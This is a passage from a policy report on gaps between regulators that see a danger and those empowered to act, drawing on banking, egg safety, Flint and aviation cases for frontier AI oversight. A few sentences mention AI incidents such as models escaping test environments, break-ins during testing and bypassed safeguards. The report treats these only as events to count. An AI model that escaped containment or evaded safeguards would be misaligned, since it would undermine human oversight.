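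#### Were the warnings really so clear?

Investigators work backwards from a disaster, which makes any earlier worry look like a clear warning. Suppose an insurer marks 10 banks out of 100 as unusually risky, and the only two banks that later fail are among those 10. Investigators who study the two failures will find an ignored warning each time. But an official who had acted on every warning would have been wrong about eight of the 10 banks.

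The evidence from the time supports some of this objection. For three years the FDIC graded Washington Mutual only slightly worse than ordinary, and it first gave the bank a D about six months before the failure. The Bank of England's worry about liquidity stands out in its minutes because readers now know what happened in August and September 2007, and there is no list of the worries that came to nothing.

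However, the risk of false alarms is a good reason for caution about drastic orders but a weak reason for refusing to let another agency look. Closing Washington Mutual in 2006, when its borrowers were still paying, would have been hard to justify. Letting the FDIC read the loan files in 2007 would have done little harm, even if the loans had turned out to be fine.

#### Unified supervisors failed too

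The FSA had both visibility into and authority over each bank, insurer and investment firm it supervised, but it still missed the danger at Northern Rock. In July 2009 the Treasury Committee concluded that the FSA had "failed dreadfully" in supervising banks, according to Risk.net's *'FSA failed dreadfully' says Treasury Committee*. The MPs thought it had lacked the confidence to push through unpopular decisions when the industry or politicians resisted. The OTS had the same problem with Washington Mutual, although it also had both visibility and authority there.

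These failures show that putting both powers in one agency is not enough. They are weaker evidence that dividing the powers did no harm. The FSA held both powers only over individual firms, while the Bank of England was responsible for monitoring the system as a whole but had no power over the firms. At Washington Mutual, the FDIC might have made up for the OTS's inaction if it could have used its backup power more quickly.

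## What studies measure about divided supervision

Economists have tried to learn how divided supervision usually turns out by comparing thousands of firms under different arrangements, since histories of failed firms cannot show this. Their studies measure what supervision costs firms, how strict it is, and how much harm it prevents, three outcomes that people often confuse. A second regulator, for example, could double a bank's paperwork and lower its ratings without preventing any failures. Most of the evidence is about costs and strictness, and none of it measures rare catastrophes.

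### Costs to firms

The Federal Register is the US government's daily journal, in which agencies publish proposed rules, final rules, and notices of hearings and enforcement actions. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, used its text from 1994 to 2019 to measure how widely each subject is spread across agencies. (The *Journal of Finance* published the final version in 2025.) They built the measure in three steps:

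1. Software sorted the text into 100 topics by finding words that tend to appear together.
2. For each topic and year, they calculated each agency's share of the words, squared the shares, added them up and subtracted the total from 1. A topic that only one agency writes about scores 0. If one agency writes 75% of the words and another writes 25%, the score is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375.
3. They sorted each company's annual report into the same topics and averaged the topic scores, giving more weight to topics that fill more of the report. A company whose report is half about a topic scoring 0.4 and half about one scoring 0.8 would get 0.6.

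Nuclear materials is one of the least fragmented topics, scoring below 0.4, while government purchasing from small businesses scores about 0.95. Financial firms write about relatively few topics, but many agencies deal with those topics, so the firms' scores are high.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues then checked whether companies did worse than others in their industry in the year after their fragmentation scores rose, controlling for the amount of regulation. In the 2022 draft, a rise of one standard deviation in fragmentation (roughly the typical difference between companies) came with extra annual overheads of about 1% of a company's assets. Productivity and profitability fell slightly, by 3% to 5% of a standard deviation, and sales and assets grew more slowly. Competition also fell, as fewer companies joined the industry and more left. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2026) summarise the published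 version, which covers 60,573 yearly company records, and add that small firms were the ones more likely to leave.

#### Is inconsistency worse than duplication?

Two agencies can burden a firm by asking for the same thing twice or by making conflicting requests. For example, one might want pollution records in metric units and the other in imperial. A firm can plan for duplicate requests, but when requests conflict, it may not know which agency to satisfy.

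To separate the effects of duplication and inconsistency, Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at documents that several agencies had written together. Agencies are unlikely to contradict each other in a shared document, so any remaining burden should come mostly from duplication. Fragmentation did less damage to companies that dealt mainly with topics covered by these documents, and the researchers concluded that inconsistency was a more important source of cost than duplication.

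The direction of this result is convincing, but "more important" may be too strong. The coefficient linking fragmentation to overheads was 0.545 on average and 0.432 for companies that dealt mainly with co-authored topics. About four-fifths of the effect therefore remained where agencies worked together. Some of the remainder could come from conflicts, because agencies wrote some of the documents on those topics alone. But writing rules jointly would probably not remove most of the cost.

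#### What the score leaves out

*Regulatory Fragmentation* reports that companies spent less on lobbying when fragmentation rose, perhaps because they couldn't tell which agency to lobby. This may be a benefit of having several regulators, since no single one is worth capturing. The study also offers some support for the idea that agencies compete for territory, on which Gersen found mixed evidence. According to the researchers' summary, officials were more likely to be promoted when their agency moved into topics outside its core expertise.

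The score is based on what agencies write and ignores their powers, so an agency that can only publish advice counts as much as one that can shut a firm down. A danger that only one agency writes about scores 0 even if that agency can do nothing about it, and a danger that no agency writes about does not appear. The study therefore measures the cost of overlap and cannot detect a gap between visibility and authority. It also leaves out any benefits of the regulation, so a government could improve its score by abolishing a useful backup regulator.

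A newer study by Iftekhar Hasan and colleagues, described in *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, has the same limitation. A rise of one standard deviation in regulatory fragmentation cut a company's chance of becoming a takeover target by about 21.7%, and companies that had faced the most fragmentation became more likely targets after it fell in 2017. Investors reacted better to the deals that went ahead despite fragmentation, presumably because buyers dropped the marginal ones.

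#### Does merging regulators save money?

About fifty countries have merged their financial regulators into one or two bodies. *A Preliminary Look at State Structures for Regulating Financial Services* (Brown and Buckley, 2019) argues that this does not show that the United States would save much by doing the same, because countries also differ in their laws, their markets and how intensively they regulate.

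Brown and Buckley compare American states instead. Between 2001 and 2004 the states used six different structures, from a separate agency for each industry to a single agency for all financial services. The comparison is fairer, but it covers only state government spending, so a merged agency could look efficient simply because it examines firms less thoroughly.

### Strictness of supervision

Regulators' strictness is hard to compare because banks can choose their regulator. The mortgage lender Countrywide, for example, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 2007, after its previous regulators had become more critical of its property appraisals and some of its loans. If a lenient agency's banks are in poor condition, the agency may have let them deteriorate or may have attracted banks that were already weak.

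Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using a 1994 law under which state and federal examiners take turns at many healthy state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. The timetable does not depend on how the bank is doing, so the researchers could compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank under the same rules. Their data run from 1996 to 2010 and use the 1-to-5 CAMELS scale, on which the OTS also rated Washington Mutual.

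In the 2013 draft, Agarwal and colleagues report that federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often, so ratings tended to rise and fall with the rotation. The two groups disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans during federal turns, but their lending did not grow more slowly.

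State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, presumably because they worried about local jobs and credit. They were also more lenient in states that spent less of their budget on training or had fewer experienced examiners. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. Examiners were stricter in states where they more often moved to financial firms.

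#### Two examiners at once

The same paper has the best direct evidence for overlap. Before the rotation, state and federal supervisors both oversaw these banks in every examination period. Agarwal and colleagues compared banks whose supervisors began taking turns with similar national banks and thrifts whose supervision did not change, for eight quarters before and after the switch. Relative to the comparison group, the banks that switched got better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. Their expenses also fell.

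Having both examiners every time therefore cost banks more and made supervision stricter, which roughly fits Landau's argument for redundancy. But the switch also halved how often a federal examiner was in charge. A federal examiner working alone every year might have been as strict, at lower cost.

#### Abolishing a lenient regulator

After the financial crisis, Congress closed the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and gave most of its work to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve. The change affected ten percent of US depository institutions, according to an earlier version of *The death of a regulator*.

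Granja and Leuz, in *The Death of a Regulator*, find that supervision of the former OTS banks became stricter. On average, those banks increased their small-business lending by roughly 10%, even though stricter supervision might be expected to reduce it. The increase was concentrated in well-capitalised banks, especially those that changed their management practices after the new supervisors arrived. This suggests that a strict supervisor can improve how a bank is run as well as limit its risks.

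It is weaker evidence for consolidation, because the OTS, the bank supervisor that closed, was unusually lenient. Closing a strict agency and giving its banks to the OTS would also have been consolidation, but it would probably have had the opposite effect.

### Harm to borrowers and investors

Strict supervision is useful only if it prevents bad outcomes. Agarwal and colleagues found that bank failures were more common in states whose examiners were more lenient than federal examiners. They also found that a bank was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" later if federal examiners had rated it more harshly than state examiners by an extra standard deviation.

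The second result is partly circular, because regulators define a problem bank as one with a CAMELS rating of 4 or 5. A tough examiner could therefore contribute to both the original disagreement and the bank's later classification as a problem bank. Counting actual failures avoids this circularity, but a state with a struggling economy might have lenient examiners and failing banks for separate reasons. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern does not prove cause and effect. They also note that the ideal rate of problem banks is above zero, since an economy needs banks to take some risks.

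#### Investment advisers

Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019) study customer complaints, a measure closer to harm, in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* At the start of 2012, the United States moved investment advisers managing between $25 million and $100 million from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to state regulators. Congress mainly wanted to free the SEC to supervise hedge funds and similar firms. The advisers' legal duties did not change.

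The researchers compared 2,089 firms that moved with 4,683 that stayed under the SEC, from 2009 to 2014. They took the change in complaints at the firms that moved and subtracted the change at the firms that stayed, a method known as difference-in-differences. On average, 1.07% of the firms' representatives received a complaint in a given year. After the transfer, the rate at firms that moved rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, or 30% to 40% of the average. (Complaints were falling across the sample as a whole, so this does not necessarily mean that more customers complained than before.)

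Allegations that advisers had misrepresented investments or breached their duty to put clients first became more common, but fraud allegations did not rise significantly. The damage seems to have come more from worse advice than from crime.

Complaints rose most where state regulators had the fewest resources, and at firms far from their regulator's office. This suggests that the rise was not a good sign, as it would have been if state regulators were better at getting customers to come forward. State regulators also seemed less likely to act when an adviser had received a complaint, though that estimate is imprecise.

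A complaint is not proof of misconduct. If the SEC supervised its remaining firms better once it had fewer of them, improvement at those firms would account for some of the difference. For this reason, Charoenwong and colleagues treat the size of the effect as only suggestive.

#### Mortgages and pre-emption

The subprime case comes closest to a visibility–authority gap, because federal pre-emption took power over national banks away from states that had seen the abuses. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) measured what happened to loans that lenders had made to riskier borrowers, then packaged and sold to investors. The data covered 2.5 million mortgages, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Columbia Law School study finds*.

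The study compared lenders with different regulators, in states with and without strict lending laws, before and after the OCC exempted national banks from those laws in February 2004. Lending standards were slipping everywhere at the time, so worse loans from national banks would not be enough to show that the exemption had an effect. The study therefore tested whether national banks' loans worsened more in states where the exemption had freed them from a strict law.

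Ding and colleagues studied states where national banks had been exempted from state lending laws. They found that these banks made more loans with risky features after the exemption, and that their loans were more likely to default than those made before. Among refinancing loans, default risk often rose more at national banks than at independent lenders, which still had to obey state law.

In states with strict laws, the share of high-cost loans made by lenders exempt from those laws rose from 16% in 2004 to 46% in 2007. The Center for Responsible Lending, which campaigns against predatory loans, reports that national banks' share of subprime lending rose from 9% to 20% in states where strict laws had previously covered them. The pre-emption argument therefore got stronger as the boom went on, even though exempt lenders still made a minority of the loans.

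The exemption came just as subprime lending took off, so national banks may have expanded into it for other reasons. The study's sample also leaves out loans that banks kept on their own books. The study supports the claim that pre-emption made some loans worse, but it cannot show how much smaller the crisis would have been without pre-emption.

### From thousands of firms to a few AI developers

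None of these studies tests the arrangement that matters most for frontier AI, where one body learns of a danger and a different one must act on it. They compare related arrangements:

| Study | What differed | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kalmenovitz and colleagues | How many agencies wrote about a topic | Several states setting similar rules for developers |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Which of two examiners was in charge | Two AI regulators taking turns |
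| Charoenwong and colleagues | Which regulator supervised a firm | Moving developers from a federal agency to state offices |
| Granja and Leuz | Whether a lenient supervisor or its replacements oversaw a bank | Replacing an AI regulator that was too close to the industry |
| Ding and colleagues | Whether state law applied to a lender | Congress overriding state AI laws |

#### What probably carries over

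The same rules can produce quite different supervision depending on which agency applies them and how well it trains its staff. This is probably also true for AI, and perhaps more so, because few officials have examined frontier models. A legislature that gives AI oversight to an emergency-management office or a small testing body should therefore pay as much attention to that agency's staff as to its legal powers.

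Local interests would probably influence state oversight of AI too. A state that depends on AI companies for jobs and tax revenue might go easy on them in a downturn, as state bank examiners did with banks. Federal oversight would not necessarily solve this, because the federal government also wants American AI companies to succeed.

Inconsistencies between state AI laws, such as different deadlines for reporting incidents, plausibly raise companies' costs. But the fragmentation studies' average cost for thousands of listed companies is a poor guide to the cost for OpenAI or Google, which can easily afford the lawyers. The studies also did not measure release delays, the burden AI developers complain about most.

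The mortgage results are a warning about bills that would override state AI laws without replacing them. Ding and colleagues favour a federal minimum that states may exceed. The comparison is imperfect, however, because state lending laws restricted the loans themselves. State AI laws mostly require documents and reports, so overriding them would remove some visibility but very little authority.

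#### What does not carry over

The size of these estimates does not carry over to frontier AI. Charoenwong and colleagues could average over 330,451 yearly records of individual advisers, so one unusual firm barely affected the results. Only a handful of developers lead in AI, and each can negotiate with the government on its own. Bank examiners could also work on a cycle of 12 or 18 months, during which an AI developer might release several new models.

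Catastrophes are rare, which makes them even harder to study. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year under one country's arrangement and 1% under another's, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that neither country has a catastrophe in ten years is 0.98¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰, or about 74%. The two countries would therefore most likely have identical records, even though one country's annual risk was half the other's.

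Researchers would have to count smaller events instead, such as break-ins during tests or serious bypasses of a model's safeguards. But a better regulator may find more of these incidents, which is the same problem researchers face with complaints about investment advisers.

Strictness would be easier to measure. The rotation study worked because state and federal examiners rated the same banks on one scale. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute both test frontier models, so they could independently rate the same models on a shared scale and publish the results. Outsiders could then see whether one was consistently more lenient, at least on average. But CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, so for now nobody outside government can make that comparison.

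## Food, water and aviation: the same problem outside finance

Divided powers also cause problems in the oversight of food, water and aviation. Official investigators with access to internal records have examined three cases closely. Egg graders saw a hazard that another department was responsible for handling. Water officials had a power but doubted that they had it. In aviation, Congress deliberately created an investigator that cannot give orders.

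### The 2010 egg recall

In August 2010, producers in Iowa recalled more than 500 million eggs that might contain *Salmonella enteritidis*, a bacterium that can kill young children and frail people. Over 230 million of them came in cartons with a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) grade mark. Health officials attributed more than 1,900 illnesses in 11 states to the eggs, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *USDA Controls Over Shell Egg Inspections* (2012).

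The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which belongs to a different department, was responsible for safety in the barns where the hens lived. It had never visited the barns of the company behind the outbreak. USDA staff knew much more:

- A USDA laboratory had known for more than four months before the recall that samples from the company's barns contained the bacterium.
- Graders filed daily sanitation reports on the site. These were generally satisfactory until mid-May and then got worse, according to Consumerist's *USDA Knew Of Poor Sanitation At Egg Facility Months Before Recall* (2010), which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.
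- Two weeks before the recall, an auditor from the grading agency went into the barns to check the hens' living conditions. He noticed rodents and a lot of manure, conditions that the FDA later gave as the probable cause of the contamination.

Neither the laboratory nor the grading agency told the FDA, and neither had a duty to. The laboratory had promised its customers confidentiality, and its officials feared that companies would send their samples elsewhere if it alone had to report positive tests. The auditor thought such conditions were common in egg barns, so he may not have seen them as a warning. "We look strictly at the quality of the egg, not the safety," a spokesman for the grading agency said in Investigate Midwest's *Cracks in the system* (2013).

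The graders' own power was very narrow. One USDA official recalled seeing sewage rise from a floor drain where a company was packing eggs. He told the managers and stopped the company from using the grade mark, but it went on packing ungraded eggs in the same place.

Both the USDA's food safety agency and the FDA had authority over egg barns, but neither inspected them. In 1999 the two agencies had divided the work on egg safety under a plan to eliminate eggs as a source of these illnesses by 2010. In 2011 the USDA's lawyers concluded that its food safety agency could inspect the barns itself, in coordination with the FDA. The agency still regarded egg safety as mainly the FDA's job and inspection as optional.

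An earlier referral might not have prevented the outbreak, and the inspector general claims only that it might have limited the recall. Even under the FDA's new safety rule, which began to apply to large producers that July, a company with a positive barn sample could keep selling eggs while it tested up to 1,000 of them. But a call from the laboratory in April would have given the FDA a good reason to visit.

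#### What changed afterwards

A second recall that November involved about 288,000 eggs from Ohio. Graders had marked 94% of them because neither the FDA nor the producer had told the graders about possible contamination (CIDRAP News, *USDA audit finds communication glitches in egg recalls*, 2011). The grading agency then required its customers to report positive tests to graders immediately.

In 2011 the grading agency and the FDA also agreed to report serious sanitation problems to each other and set up an online referral system. The FDA gave the agency's staff examples of what to report. It aimed to inspect every farm covered by its new rule by the end of that year, according to the FDA (2012).

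These repairs were sensible and needed no new statute. However, a broader agreement between the FDA and the USDA was not binding, and the laboratory's results remained confidential. The laboratory received 387 submissions between July 2010 and September 2011, and 320 tested positive. More than a year later, the inspector general was still asking how the USDA planned to share such results.

### Flint and the power that officials doubted

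In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began treating water from the Flint River. It left out the additive that keeps pipes from corroding, and lead began to leach into the drinking water of a system that served nearly 100,000 people.

States normally enforce federal drinking-water law. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can issue an emergency order if contamination may present an imminent and substantial danger to health, and state and local authorities have not acted to protect people. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Drinking Water Contamination in Flint, Michigan* (2016) concludes that the EPA's regional office had enough information on both points by June 2015:

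- In February it had received test results of 6 parts of lead per billion. A city of Flint's size must control corrosion if the level exceeds 5.
- In April the state admitted that Flint was not controlling corrosion, after claiming in February that it was.
- By June at least four homes had more than 15 parts per billion, the level at which a water utility must take further steps.
- Neither the state nor the city had warned residents about lead.

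The EPA issued its order on 21 January 2016, about seven months later. By then Flint had already taken the most useful steps, returning to Detroit's water in October and starting to add a corrosion inhibitor in December. An order in June could have required the city and state to provide other drinking water while they fixed the problem.

The regional office believed it was legally barred from acting because the state was already acting. The EPA had rejected this reading in guidance from 1991, which instructed regional offices to act if the state's response was too weak or too slow and allowed them to act alongside the state.

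But the guidance gave no examples of an inadequate response, and a cautious official would have found little precedent in other regions for such an order. The EPA had rarely issued one to a city in a state that ran its own water programme. Most of its orders applied in Wyoming and on tribal land, where it enforces the law directly.

EPA headquarters also had doubts. Its enforcement office got its first briefing in September and recommended an order, but the regional office refused. The enforcement office could issue orders itself only in cases that crossed regions or had national significance, and it deferred to the region. The head of the EPA could have stepped in at any time but did not until January.

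Flint counts as inaction because the regulator could lawfully have issued a useful order. In practice, doubt about a power can have the same effect as not having it, but doubt is much easier to resolve. The inspector general recommended clearer guidance with examples, checklists for when to consider an order, and staff training.

Legal doubt may not be the whole explanation. Ordering a state to act is politically awkward, and a supposed legal bar gives officials a convenient reason to avoid it. The regional office's reading did have some basis, since the law makes state inaction a condition. Clearer guidance would at least have removed legal doubt as an excuse.

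### Why aviation separates investigation from regulation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. It can recommend changes but cannot require anyone to adopt them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and aircraft makers and runs air traffic control.

Congress deliberately separated investigating crashes from writing safety rules. The National Transportation Safety Board began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. In 1974 Congress moved it out, reasoning that an investigator must be independent of every other agency. The FAA's own decisions may have contributed to a crash, so if it led the investigations, it would often be investigating itself. After a panel came off an Alaska Airlines plane in flight in 2024, for example, the board found that the FAA's ineffective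 oversight of Boeing had contributed to the accident. The board would have the same conflict of interest if it also wrote the rules.

#### The duty to respond

The board's recommendations carry weight partly because the government has to answer them. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of a recommendation. An acceptance must include a timetable, and a refusal must give detailed reasons. The board publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free online database. The Secretary must also report to Congress every year on airline recommendations, explaining any refusals and missed deadlines. (Some financial regulators have similar comply-or-explain duties.)

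Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. This is impressive for a body that cannot compel anyone, but it overstates how well the system works because it leaves out open recommendations. Closing a recommendation usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The figure also covers all kinds of transport and recipients other than the FAA.

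The FAA's record is weaker. The Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism's *Up in the Air* reports that nearly 25% of the board's recommendations to the FAA since 2000 either ended in action the board considered unacceptable or were replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. In 2025 the board closed 17 aviation recommendations as acceptable and eight as unacceptable.

### The January 2025 collision near Washington

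On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. A published helicopter route ran under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying along the eastern bank of the Potomac at the route's maximum altitude would pass about 75 feet below a landing plane.

The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, set out the evidence for Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026). Several sets of data had recorded close encounters near the airport:

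| Type of data | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls between planes and helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Automatic cockpit instructions to climb or descend | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| Planes and helicopters within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | About 390 a month |
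| Helicopters on the two main routes within 500 feet of a plane | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 |

The FAA had access to most of this information but did not use it to measure the risk of a collision. Its software flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none of the events as a near midair collision.

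Air traffic controllers had noticed the danger. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route. Members recalled that senior managers gave little explanation for not adopting the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, and the FAA refused because it used such marks only for traffic on the ground.

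Before the crash, the FAA had the data, warnings from its own controllers and full power to change the route, so the separation between the FAA and the board did not cause this failure.

Some of the danger looks clearer in hindsight. Pilots and controllers had handled thousands of close encounters safely, which made them seem normal, and the FAA had no standard definition of "too close". But a map of the radar data showed a cluster of these encounters at the accident site, and FAA officials acknowledged at the board's hearing that they had missed the signs.

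#### Did the board's advice help?

After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that tour planes in busy areas carry equipment that receives other aircraft's positions and sounds an alert. The board sent a follow-up letter to the Federal Aviation Administration, which replied 13 months later, in November 2024, that its existing requirements were adequate and did not require the new equipment.

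That recommendation would not have covered the airliner that crashed near Washington. But in the NTSB's simulation of the accident, similar equipment would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the warning they received. The board's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to implement earlier recommendations as a contributing factor. The board has an interest in reaching that conclusion, and it also found many other causes, including the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the plane.

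The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the crash. On 11 March 2025 the board urgently recommended closing part of the helicopter route whenever planes were using the runway in question. Three days later the FAA removed that part from its charts altogether.

Progress on the wider problems has been slower. The board issued 50 more recommendations in January 2026. Six months later Homendy complained that "we are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps", according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026). Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* reports that the Senate and the House had passed different bills and not yet reconciled them. Six months is a short wait by the board's usual standards, but the contrast with March 2025 suggests that its advice is most likely to be followed when a recent disaster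 makes refusal embarrassing.

Information alone sometimes helped. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures without anyone ordering it to.

### What frontier AI lacks

| Condition | Eggs, 2010 | Flint, 2015 | NTSB and FAA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public record of warnings | No | Very little | Yes, for recommendations | Mostly no |
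| Deadline for a reply | No | No | 90 days | Four months, for some AI systems in the EU |
| Recipient with clear authority | Yes, the FDA, but USDA staff had no duty to tell it | In the guidance, but officials doubted it | Yes | In the EU, once a model is on the market |
| Time to learn from accidents | Yes | Some | Yes | Little |

Like the NTSB, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute can examine but not give orders. The NTSB can send its findings to the FAA, but neither the United States nor Britain has an equivalent regulator for AI developers, and this is the most serious problem in both countries. If Congress required a written reply to every CAISI finding, it would first have to decide who should reply. It could choose the developer, since the NTSB also addresses recommendations to manufacturers, but a developer that refused would face no regulator.

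The NTSB also has a legal mandate to investigate, whereas outside investigators could examine OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face only because the company gave them access. But a mandate does not guarantee cooperation. Homendy reports that the FAA repeatedly failed to provide information the board had requested.

The EU has a body to receive information about frontier models, the AI Office, but doubt about legal authority could delay action, as it did in Flint. Officials and companies already disagree about whether the Commission can act before a model's release. The Commission could reduce this doubt without waiting for a new law by publishing examples of when it would intervene.

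If only one AI testing body had to report its results to a regulator, developers could take their models to another. The egg laboratory had the same problem, and its officials told the inspector general that they would not object to reporting if every public and private laboratory had to do the same. A similar rule for AI would need to cover all testers, and probably the developers' own tests too.

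A public record would be fairly easy to create, but most current arrangements keep warnings confidential. California exempts AI incident reports from its public-records law, and CAISI no longer publishes its assessments. The NTSB has recommended defining close encounters between aircraft objectively and listing them in a public database. AI developers and governments could do something similar for events such as a model escaping its test environment, though agreeing on definitions would be harder.

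Time is the condition governments can do least about. In September 2022, a seaplane crash in Washington state killed ten people. The NTSB recommended that the manufacturer improve its maintenance instructions, and did not close those recommendations until April 2026. The process was slow but still useful, because the same type of plane was still flying. A more powerful AI model, however, may replace the last one within two or three months.

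Even aviation's 90-day deadline would be too long for some AI risks. If harm takes 30 days on average to occur, there is about a 95% chance that it has happened by day 90, when the regulator has done no more than send a letter. Regulators of frontier AI will therefore have to learn mostly from near misses, and someone needs to be clearly responsible for counting them.

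## Connecting separate regulators: councils, backup powers and triggers

Merging agencies takes years and can destroy expertise, so governments more often leave powers divided and try to connect them. They can require agencies to respond to each other, seat them on a council, let one agency step in when another does nothing, or set in advance what must happen when a measurement crosses a threshold. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also been arranging for outside evaluators to work in their offices.

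### Duties to share, refer and reply

The simplest way to connect regulators is through written duties. A duty to share requires one agency to give another access to its files, a duty to refer requires officials to pass on a serious finding without waiting for a request, and a duty to reply requires the recipient to respond by a deadline. The egg laboratory in 2010 had no duty to share or refer its findings. The NTSB benefits from a duty to reply.

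But an answer does little good if the regulator lacks the power to fix the problem. In Britain, certain consumer groups can send a financial regulator a "super-complaint", which the regulator must answer within 90 days. In September 2016 the group Which? complained that banks did too little for customers whom fraudsters had tricked into transferring money. The Payment Systems Regulator answered that December, but banks did not have to reimburse most such victims until October 2024, after Parliament had removed a legal obstacle that kept the regulator from requiring it.

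For AI, the US Commerce Secretary could create a duty of this kind without a new law, because CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security are both in the Commerce Department. CAISI would send the bureau any test result above an agreed level of danger, and the bureau would have, say, three days to act or explain in writing why it had not. The explanation could stay classified as long as a congressional committee could read it. This would fix the handover of test results, but the bureau would still lack authority to act beyond export controls.

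### The US Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) in 2010, after a crisis in which no American agency was responsible for the financial system as a whole. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the other nine voting members are an independent insurance expert and the heads of eight federal financial regulators.

FSOC, which is not a regulator, can recommend that a member agency act or, if no agency has the power, that Congress pass a law, but neither has to agree. According to Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), FSOC has used its formal procedure for making recommendations to agencies once in 15 years, in 2012, on money market funds. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission reportedly asked for that recommendation because most of the other commissioners would not vote for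 reform. The commission later adopted new rules. Congress has not acted on any of the few recommendations FSOC has made to it.

FSOC also publishes an annual report of several hundred pages on possible threats. The 2022 edition had a text box about interest-rate risk on page 38. Regulators took no public action, and three of the four largest bank failures in American history occurred the following spring, largely because of that risk. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility that a report listing every threat prioritizes none. A referral duty for AI could fail in the same way if its threshold were too low.

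#### Four designations

FSOC's strongest power is designation. By a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, it can place a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. With all ten seats filled, that takes seven votes, and the Treasury Secretary has a veto. FSOC has used the power on four companies:

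| Company | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

MetLife sued, and a federal judge ruled that its designation was arbitrary and capricious because FSOC had not assessed how likely the insurer was to fall into financial distress and had refused to consider what designation would cost it. The first Trump administration dropped the appeal. No company has held a designation since October 2018.

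GE Capital sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term borrowing by 86% before FSOC released it from designation, though its parent also had commercial reasons for shrinking it. Prudential was larger when FSOC released it than when FSOC designated it, and FSOC redacted much of its explanation for the release.

The Federal Reserve struggled to adapt bank rules to insurers and never finished the special rules for these companies, so none of the four ever had to follow them. A legislature that wants to designate AI developers should therefore decide what they will have to do, and who is competent to supervise them, before it debates which ones to designate.

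#### The 2026 proposal

FSOC's guidance on designation has changed with each administration. The 2019 version made designation harder and the 2023 version made it easier. In March 2026 FSOC voted unanimously to propose making it harder again. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) sets out the main changes:

- FSOC would first try to deal with a risky activity across the whole market, and consider designating a company only if that failed.
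- It would assess how likely the company was to get into serious difficulty, and designate it only if the expected benefits justified the costs.
- Early in a review, it would tell the company and its regulators what they could do to avoid designation, and would expect them to deal with the material risks within 180 days.
- It could notify the responsible agency of a risk and request a written reply with proposed actions and a timetable.

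ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) should look at activities across markets before it singles out individual firms. That is a fair concern, since a designated company bears costs that its competitors escape. But FSOC can only recommend rules for an activity, whereas designation brings a company under supervision whether or not its current regulator agrees. The Congressional Research Service also found that agencies had adopted almost no activity-based rules since 2019.

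The most useful part of the proposal for closing a visibility–authority gap is its request for a written reply, even though the request would not bind the agency. FSOC was still working on the final text in July, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). At its September meeting, it voted only on its budget and earlier minutes, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

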